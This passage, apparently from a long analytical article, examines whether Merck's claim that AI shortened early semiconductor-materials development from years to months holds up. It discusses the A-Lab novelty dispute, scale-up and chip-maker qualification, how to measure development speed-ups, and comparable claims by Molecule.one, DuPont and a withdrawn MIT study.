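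For example, X-rays can distinguish the ordered and disordered forms of magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄. The predicted ordered crystal has layers about 4.20 ångströms apart. At the A-Lab's X-ray wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, Bragg's law gives a peak at 21.1°. In the disordered form, X-rays reflected from layers halfway between these cancel the peak. The measured pattern had no peak at that angle.

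The size of the crystal's repeating unit supports the same conclusion. It is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in a mixed crystal of the two it changes almost in proportion to the nickel content. The A-Lab's product measured 4.203, which corresponds to about 26% nickel. Nickel makes up 25% of the metal atoms in Mg₃NiO₄, so an ordinary mixed crystal of the two oxides explains the result. Chemists had studied such mixtures for years.

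For some products, X-rays could not show whether the material was new. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions of one lead compound had practically the same pattern. Leeman and colleagues reproduced the measurement with a known disordered compound and tin oxide. They argued that anyone who claims a new material must first rule out such known explanations.

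Robert Palgrave of University College London, a co-author of the later critique, posted the first criticisms online. Ceder replied in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he published additional data and maintained that the A-Lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a human could analyse the patterns better, but said the purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In an *Author Correction* later published in *Nature*, the A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The team removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 by hand. It confirmed 36, while four remained inconclusive. The corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%. The 36 in the critique are a different set, which includes two products that needed human help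 and leaves out those with a low yield.

The correction largely settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour. The A-Lab's success rate is still in dispute because the corrected paper counts partially disordered versions of a target as successes. The two sides can agree on what a powder contains and still disagree on whether the A-Lab made its target. The difference matters to a chip maker if disorder changes a property it needs, such as resistance.

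The A-Lab's measured speed also depends on what one counts. Xu, Wang and colleagues argue in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) that laboratories should report attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. The A-Lab attempted 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and ended up with 36 confirmed targets, about two a day. Of the recipes, 30% produced their target.

Some failures had physical causes that better planning alone could not remove. Slow reactions affected 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make. The robots had no procedure for regrinding a sample between heatings, but when the researchers reground the products of these failed attempts by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more compounds. In another case, an ingredient evaporated before it could react, which changed the proportions of the mixture.

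The A-Lab now uses newer software to identify its products, followed by a check by human experts, as *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) describes. *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a dataset of 1,351 X-ray measurements on 1,035 of the laboratory's samples, still includes a small fraction of substances that nobody could identify reliably. (The precursors in its title are starting powders, not the vapours that chip makers use.)

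Precursor molecules are less prone to this mistake. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that changing a molecular compound's composition usually alters its crystal structure and properties in an obvious way. In an inorganic solid, some atoms can replace others while the structure stays the same. The films that precursors leave behind are inorganic solids, so a team that automates film tests should measure composition directly as well as structure. Otherwise an optimiser may learn from films that the software has misidentified.

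### From a few grams to a steady supply

A reaction that worked well in a flask can behave differently in a larger reactor. A 1,000-litre reactor of the same shape as a one-litre flask has 1,000 times the volume but only 100 times the surface, so each litre has a tenth of the surface through which to lose heat. If the reaction releases heat, the mixture may get hotter than it did in the flask and form new impurities, or the reaction may even run out of control. Engineers can add the ingredients more slowly or install more cooling, but they have to test the new procedure.

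Some precursors are dangerous. Trimethylaluminium (TMA), the aluminium precursor from the inhibitor experiments, catches fire in air. MoO₂Cl₂ reacts with moisture and can release corrosive hydrogen chloride, so the plant, the containers and the chip maker's pipes all have to keep air out.

Purity is also harder to maintain in production, because metal can enter from the reactor, a valve or the container. Even one part per billion of iron amounts to about 11 trillion atoms in a gram of precursor. Merck has to measure such traces in every batch and show that batches made months apart behave the same, which it cannot do with a single excellent laboratory sample.

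New substances may also need regulatory approval. In the United States, a company generally has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical commercially, and the review can take longer. This delay does not apply to compounds already on the agency's inventory.

Researchers outside Merck also see production as a growing obstacle. *Singapore uses AI to hasten the discovery of recipes for next-gen semiconductors* (Lee, 2026) describes a new laboratory of the National University of Singapore and the University of Toronto that will run thousands of rapid experiments to find recipes for mass production. Brandon Sutherland of the Acceleration Consortium, which helped to release BayBE, said the gap between the materials AI can predict and the materials people can make keeps growing.

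### Qualification by the chip maker

The chip maker starts by depositing simple films on plain wafers, much like Merck's own. It then tests the material in the narrow structures of a real chip and, if it works there, makes complete chips with it. A film that was perfect on a plain wafer can still fail when a later step heats it or exposes it to an etch gas.

According to Weling, early tests of simple films on a plain wafer take less than a week at Intermolecular. Tests on complete chips take much longer because each wafer goes through hundreds of steps. If those steps take three months and the chip maker needs four rounds of changes, this stage alone takes a year.

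Reliability tests add more time. In one common test, engineers speed up ageing by running finished chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or almost six weeks. Even if none fails, they must test about 300 chips to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

Access to equipment can be as scarce as time. A chip maker that tests a new material on a production machine loses output and risks contaminating later wafers. Semiconductor Digest's *Discovery of new PVD chalcogenide materials for memory applications* notes that memory manufacturers find it hard to test many materials without compromising production or data quality. Outside laboratories such as Intermolecular can do the first screening, but the chip maker must still run the final tests on its own process.

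Approval usually covers both the material and how the supplier makes it. If Merck later changes a raw material, a purification step or the plant, the customer may want to repeat some of the tests. Starting qualification with a recipe that Merck still expects to change is therefore risky, even if it would save time.

### How much of the whole path gets shorter

Merck has not published how long scale-up and qualification take, so any calculation of how much the claimed speedup would shorten the whole path is only illustrative. If the whole path takes eight years and early-stage development falls from 2.5 years to 0.4, the total falls to 5.9 years. In this example, making the early stage 84% shorter reduces the total by 26%. Even if the early stage took no time, the total would still be 5.5 years.

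The assumed total makes a large difference:

| Whole path before | Whole path after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.9 years | 42% |
| 8 years | 5.9 years | 26% |
| 10 years | 7.9 years | 21% |

The range fits Beckmann's remark that Merck's researchers work on what customers will introduce in five to ten years, but he was describing how far ahead Merck plans, not a measured development time.

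These totals also assume that a candidate can move to the next stage as soon as it is ready, but Merck itself warned that projects can stall at the handovers between fields, even when each department gets good results. The warning appeared in its article of 24 November 2026, which the magazine labelled as advertising. The article also said that AI use has concentrated on early research and that the bottleneck then moves. If faster searches deliver six candidates a year and the scale-up team can handle only two, the queue grows by four every year.

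A faster search can still be valuable when the later stages take as long as before, because the team can try more ideas. The team could complete six searches of 0.4 years each in the 2.5 years that one search used to take. If each search produces one candidate with an independent 20% chance of passing all later tests, the chance that at least one passes rises from 20% to 74%. Merck and its customers need the capacity to test all six candidates to get that benefit.

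## Checking whether years really became months

Merck claims that early semiconductor materials development used to take two or three years and now takes a few months. To check this, an outsider needs to know what Merck timed, on which projects, and what else changed in between. Xu and colleagues proposed rules for reporting speed in automated laboratories, and most of them also apply to a company's claim. They argue that a speed-up has a clear meaning only if both durations cover the same work. A laboratory can report a larger speed-up by using easier tests, running more instruments side by side, or not counting set-up time and human labour, even while it confirms fewer findings for the same resources.

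### Work out what the saving requires

If a project consists of repeated rounds of making and testing, its length is

T = F + n × c

Here n is the number of rounds and c is the cycle time, from choosing an experiment to having its result. F is work that happens only once, such as agreeing on a specification. With F left out for now, the earlier invented project of 30 four-week rounds takes 120 weeks. The team can reduce the rounds, the cycle time, or both:

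| | Four-week rounds | One-week rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 rounds | 120 weeks | 30 weeks |
| 15 rounds | 60 weeks | 15 weeks |

Halving the number of rounds leaves 60 weeks, still more than a year. Merck's published saving of about 50% for BayBE, measured against a weak baseline, would therefore not be enough by itself to reach "a few months". The team reaches 15 weeks only if it also cuts each round to a week.

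One-off work makes the target harder to reach. If F stays at 12 weeks, the total falls from 132 weeks to 27, a speed-up of slightly less than five times instead of eight.

Weekly rounds are realistic when a team is adjusting a process and already has the precursor. They are much harder when a chemist has to make and purify a new molecule each time. If five of the 15 rounds need a new molecule and still take four weeks each, while the other ten take one week each, the total is 30 weeks, or about seven months.

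It is uncertain how far software can reduce the number of rounds. Adesiji and colleagues found a median speed-up of six in their survey, which would cut 30 rounds to five and 120 weeks to 20, enough for Merck's claim. But only two of the 33 speed-ups they list involve a comparison with people. In one, a search for a synthesis temperature, the factor was 1.3, which would leave 23 rounds and 92 weeks. In the other, on battery electrolytes, random search appears to have been 1.3 times as fast as people, and an optimiser was six times as fast as random search. If both figures refer to the same target, the optimiser was almost eight times as fast as people.

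The survey has other limits as a guide to Merck's laboratories. Its speed-ups measure the reduction in the number of experiments, not the time saved. Only seven of the 33 speed-ups come from new physical experiments with both methods, and those seven range from 2.5 to 56. The rest come from replayed data or computer models. Adesiji and colleagues also found that only about 40% of 111 studies of self-driving laboratories had tried to measure a benefit, and a team whose optimiser did badly has less reason to publish.

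Xu and colleagues describe an example from battery research of how to shorten rounds. Testing how long a battery lasts normally means charging and discharging it until it wears out. Peter Attia and colleagues instead predicted the lifetime from the first cycles, which let them screen 224 fast-charging methods in 16 days before validating the results. To do the same, a precursor team would need an equally reliable early measurement.

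### Fix the start and the end

Development time should be measured between two events with dates in the company's records, such as the day the team accepts a specification and the day it sends the first sample to a chip maker. Merck has not published the start and end points it used, so the old and new durations may cover different work.

Merck would also have to say whether it means calendar time or working time. Suppose a team completes 15 one-week rounds but waits three weeks for a deposition chamber between rounds. The project then takes 57 weeks, of which 15 are working time. Only the 57-week total matters to a customer waiting for a material.

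The end point also needs a quality requirement. Suppose 100 films are equally good, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest of the 100 readings will be about 0.125 too high on average, because choosing the highest reading selects the film with the largest upward error. Xu and colleagues therefore want a fresh test of any selected result. For a precursor, that would mean ending the timed period only when a new batch also meets the specification.

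### Find the baseline

"Two to three years" could be an average over Merck's past projects, a manager's recollection, or an industry rule of thumb. These differ greatly in their value as evidence. Merck would have to disclose which projects the figure comes from, when they ran, and what tools the teams had.

The old figure's date matters because Merck adopted its tools in stages. It bought Intermolecular in 2019 and was using BayBE in dozens of projects by the end of 2023. Beckmann listed generative AI for designing etch gases in November 2024. If the old figure dates from before 2019, the improvement took at least seven years and includes several generations of equipment and software. A fall from 30 months to four over seven years equals a 25% reduction each year, which is impressive but much less sudden than the headline suggests. If the old figure dates from 2023, the baseline already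 included some AI, and the recent change would be more remarkable.

Merck's archive of 1.7 million experiments should contain dates, so the company could calculate a baseline by measuring the time between the first and last experiments of each old project. This would be more reliable than anyone's memory, although it would miss projects with incomplete records.

### Count every project

No public source gives the number of projects behind Merck's figures or names a material it developed in a few months. A single fast project would show that such speed is possible, but to show that it is normal, Merck would have to list every project started after a certain date, including abandoned and ongoing ones.

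When a method is new, an average that leaves out unfinished projects will be too low, because only the quickest projects have had time to finish. Suppose a company has started ten projects at different times. One finished after three months and another after five. Two more started four months ago, and the other six have run for more than five months. The company can truthfully report that its finished projects took four months on average, although eight of the ten are still unfinished.

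Statisticians handle this with the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It gives the share of projects still unfinished after time t:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

The formula has one factor for each time, up to t, at which a project finished. In each factor, d is the number of projects that finished at that time, and n is the number known to be still running just before then. In the example, the first factor is 9/10. The two recent projects then leave the calculation because their status after four months is unknown, so the second factor is 6/7. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.77, so an estimated 77% of projects take longer than five months.

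Failures can affect the comparison as much as delays. If the old method took 30 months and succeeded half the time, each success took an average of 60 months of project time. If a new method takes four months but succeeds once in ten attempts, each success takes an average of 40. The time per attempt has fallen by 87%, but the time per success has fallen by only a third. Merck would therefore have to publish its success rate with the durations.

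### Compare equally new materials

A company can shorten its average project time without speeding up any project. Suppose a new molecule takes 36 months and a new version of an existing mixture takes six. If 80% of projects are for new molecules and the rest are for new versions of mixtures, the average is 30 months. If the share for new molecules drops to 20%, the average is 12 months, a fall of 60%.

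Reporting each kind of project separately would fix this. Merck could sensibly group its projects into new molecules, known compounds put to a new use, and changes to existing mixtures. It has not said which group its figures describe. Molybdenum dioxydichloride would count as a known compound put to a new use, since chemists already knew how to make it.

Merck could also report how similar each new molecule is to the closest known compound. Drug researchers already do something comparable. According to *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, most of the molecular frameworks that the new process makes do not appear exactly in two large commercial catalogues. Looking for exact matches is a fairly weak test, because a molecule that differs from a known one by a single atom would pass, but anyone with access to the catalogues can repeat it.

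### Separate AI from everything else that changed

Xu and colleagues suggest a two-by-two experiment to find out what each change contributes. Teams are split across the four combinations of old or new method for choosing experiments and old or new equipment. All have the same goal, starting information and budget. The earlier table of 120, 60, 30 and 15 weeks can be read as the results of this experiment if AI halved the rounds and new equipment shortened the cycle time.

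In that example, AI saves 60 weeks if the company introduces it first, but only 15 if the fast equipment is already there, so a statement such as "AI saved us 60 weeks" depends on which came first. The ratios are more stable. AI makes the project twice as fast in either laboratory, and the equipment makes it four times as fast with either method of choosing.

Merck is unlikely to run 120-week projects just for a comparison, but it could compare teams that received the tools at different times. In June 2026, the company still wanted its AI co-scientist to become the primary tool for research, which suggests that some teams were using it more than others. The comparison could overstate the tools' effect, because the most capable or enthusiastic teams may adopt new tools first and would probably have been faster anyway.

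The most obvious alternative explanation for faster development is higher spending. A second deposition chamber, for example, can halve the time that samples wait, without any AI. Merck KGaA says its electronics business has invested more than €3 billion in capacity and innovation worldwide over the last five years. That averages about €600 million a year, or roughly a sixth of the business's 2023 sales. Much of it went into production sites, and Merck has not said how much went into development laboratories.

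Extra staff can have a similar effect. If a company expands a team from 4 people to 12 and the project takes 10 months instead of 30, the work still amounts to 120 person-months. Customers benefit from the earlier result, but researchers have not become more productive. Merck would have to disclose staff hours and instrument hours per project, before and after it adopted AI, to rule this out.

### Look for products that reached customers

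The most specific public result of Merck's AI work is the library of etch gases in Beckmann's 2024 slides. Merck developed the gases with a customer. According to the slides, the gases etch deep structures quickly and selectively, work in existing factories, and can be scaled up at a reasonable cost. This is good evidence that the AI tools contributed to usable candidates. But the slides do not identify the gases or the customer, and they include no durations or sales figures, so they cannot show whether development time fell from years to months.

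Merck's financial results for 2026 don't show whether development time fell from years to months either. In the second quarter, group sales were €5.4 billion, and Merck raised its forecast for the year to as much as €21.8 billion, according to *Merck upgrades its full-year guidance* (2026). Semiconductor Solutions, the electronics unit that sells chip materials, was among the three main sources of growth. *Merck Delivers Solid Q3 2026 Results and Advances Strategic Priorities* (2026) reported the same for the third quarter.

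Chip makers buy more of the materials they have already approved when they produce more AI chips, which explains that growth more simply than faster development does. Beckmann told Investment Reports that Merck works five to ten years ahead, so a material that left early development in 2026 should have almost no sales yet. The lack of such sales is therefore not evidence against Merck's claim.

Merck could provide earlier, more useful evidence by publishing how many new materials it sends to chip makers each year and what share of them pass the first round of tests. If early development has become several times faster and the number of projects has stayed the same, the number of materials sent should rise within a year or two. If that number rose while the pass rate fell, it would suggest that Merck is sending out weaker materials sooner.

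### How much other claims disclose

On its page for customers, Merck says it has cut the time for process changes from six months to six weeks, a speed-up of about 4.3 times. Going from two and a half years to four months would be a speed-up of 7.5 times. Merck also says it solves quality problems in weeks instead of months or years, predicts quality deviations to increase its customers' yield, and has reduced waste by 35%.

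The larger speed-up is for the less predictable task, which is surprising because a process change starts with a known product and specification and should be easier to plan and automate. This may be because changes to an existing product often need a customer's approval, which software cannot speed up. Merck may also have measured the two figures differently. The page does not include a baseline, number of cases or method for any of the figures.

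Google DeepMind and the chemistry company Molecule.one have disclosed far more about their 31-day project. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* links to a preprint, names the AI model as Gemini 4, and shows the reaction, so other chemists can try to reproduce it. *ИИ спланировал 384 химических эксперимента за 30 минут*, a news report based on information from the company, gives a timeline. The work began on 2 October. The task was to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule so that its two neighbouring parts join through carbon atoms. The system had a concept after three days and a plan for 384 experiments by 12 October. It wrote the plan in 30 minutes, and chemists then checked and corrected it. The first experiments did not work as hoped.

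The laboratory was exceptionally fast. Molecule.one (2025) reported running 12,000 reactions a week, each with only microlitres of liquid. At that rate, 384 reactions take less than six hours, so most of the 31 days must have gone to other work. Piotr Byrski, who heads the company, told TechCrunch that it had built the laboratory for AI models to use, an idea that sounded silly four years earlier (Сизов, 2026, in a Ukrainian version of the article). The 31 days exclude those years of preparation, which is reasonable for measuring how fast the laboratory works now, but a company starting from nothing could not expect the same result in a month.

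An earlier project in the same laboratory used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and found an additive that raises the yield of a reaction important for making some drugs. Jastrzębski wrote in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that it took three months from the initial idea to a finished preprint. Those three months include writing the paper, while the later project's 31 days end with the confirmed reaction. The earlier project also had a much more open-ended goal, so the two durations don't show that the laboratory became three times faster.

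DuPont, an American chemical company, has made a more cautious announcement than Merck. *DuPont Announces Collaboration with Microsoft and NobleAI to Accelerate R&D Innovation* describes wider access to AI tools, including machine learning that helps scientists and engineers innovate faster. It gives no measured time saving, so the claim of faster innovation can't be checked yet.

| Claim | Start and end | Comparison | Projects | Public evidence |
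|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck: early development cut to a few months | Not defined | Two to three years, source unknown | Not given | Data on BayBE only |
| Merck: process changes cut to six weeks | Not defined | Six months, source unknown | Not given | None |
| Google DeepMind and Molecule.one: new process in 31 days | Task set on 2 October; confirmed reaction | No matched project | One | Preprint and reaction |
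| DuPont: faster innovation | No duration claimed | None | None | None |

Even the best-documented of these claims is about chemistry on a tiny scale. Molecule.one did not have to purify grams of a compound to parts-per-billion impurity levels or grow a film with it, and those steps take much of the time in a precursor project.

### The materials study that MIT disowned

For a few months, there seemed to be strong evidence from a company much like Merck. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a November 2024 paper by an economics PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described the introduction of an AI tool at a US firm with more than 1,000 researchers. The Decoder reported that the paper claimed teams with AI produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and created 17% more product innovations than teams without it. Merck's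 claim lacks this kind of large comparison with a control group.

MIT disowned the paper in May 2025. Its statement *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) said the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. MIT had asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn because the author had not done so. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, economists thanked in a footnote to the paper, had reported concerns to the university, and an internal review followed in February. The two economists made their view public because the paper was still influencing forecasts about AI and science, although no journal had published it.

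Student privacy rules prevented MIT from disclosing the outcome of the review, so the public does not know exactly what was wrong with the data. MIT's statement means that nobody should use the paper's numbers to argue that AI does or does not affect work in materials laboratories.

The paper attracted wide attention, but the effect it reported was far smaller than the one Merck reports and would have given Merck's claim little support anyway. If a team produces 44% more materials in the same time, the average time per material falls by 31%, because 1/1.44 is 0.69. A development time of 30 months would become about 21 months.

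### The case for believing Merck

The best argument for Merck's figures is that halving the number of rounds and cutting each round to a quarter of its length are both realistic. Optimisers have often needed fewer than half as many experiments, at least compared with simple methods. Rounds a quarter as long are plausible where samples used to wait for instruments, or where one wafer can now hold many experiments.

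Simulation can add to this by eliminating rounds. If each molecule takes four weeks, and a week of computing rules out ten that chemists would otherwise have made one after another, it saves 40 weeks. Merck also has the other resources it needs, including laboratories for rapid film tests, a supercomputer and a large archive of past results.

The claim also covers only the stage in which software has helped most, as Merck acknowledged in its paid article. Merck did not claim faster development all the way to production, as a company trying to exaggerate as much as possible could have.

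Merck may also have an innocent reason for giving so little detail, since competitors could use the name of a material and the date of its development to work out what a chip maker plans to build. Merck could avoid this by letting an independent auditor compare the dates of all its projects and publish only the durations, the success rate and the type of material.

These arguments are strongest for mixtures and for known compounds in new uses, where a team can start experiments almost immediately and repeat them quickly. They are weaker for a completely new precursor, because synthesis and stability tests can take weeks even if the software identified a good candidate. Developing a new precursor in a few months is believable if the first or second molecule works. For that to be typical, Merck's simulations would have to identify a good molecule almost every time, and the company has published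 no data on how often they do.
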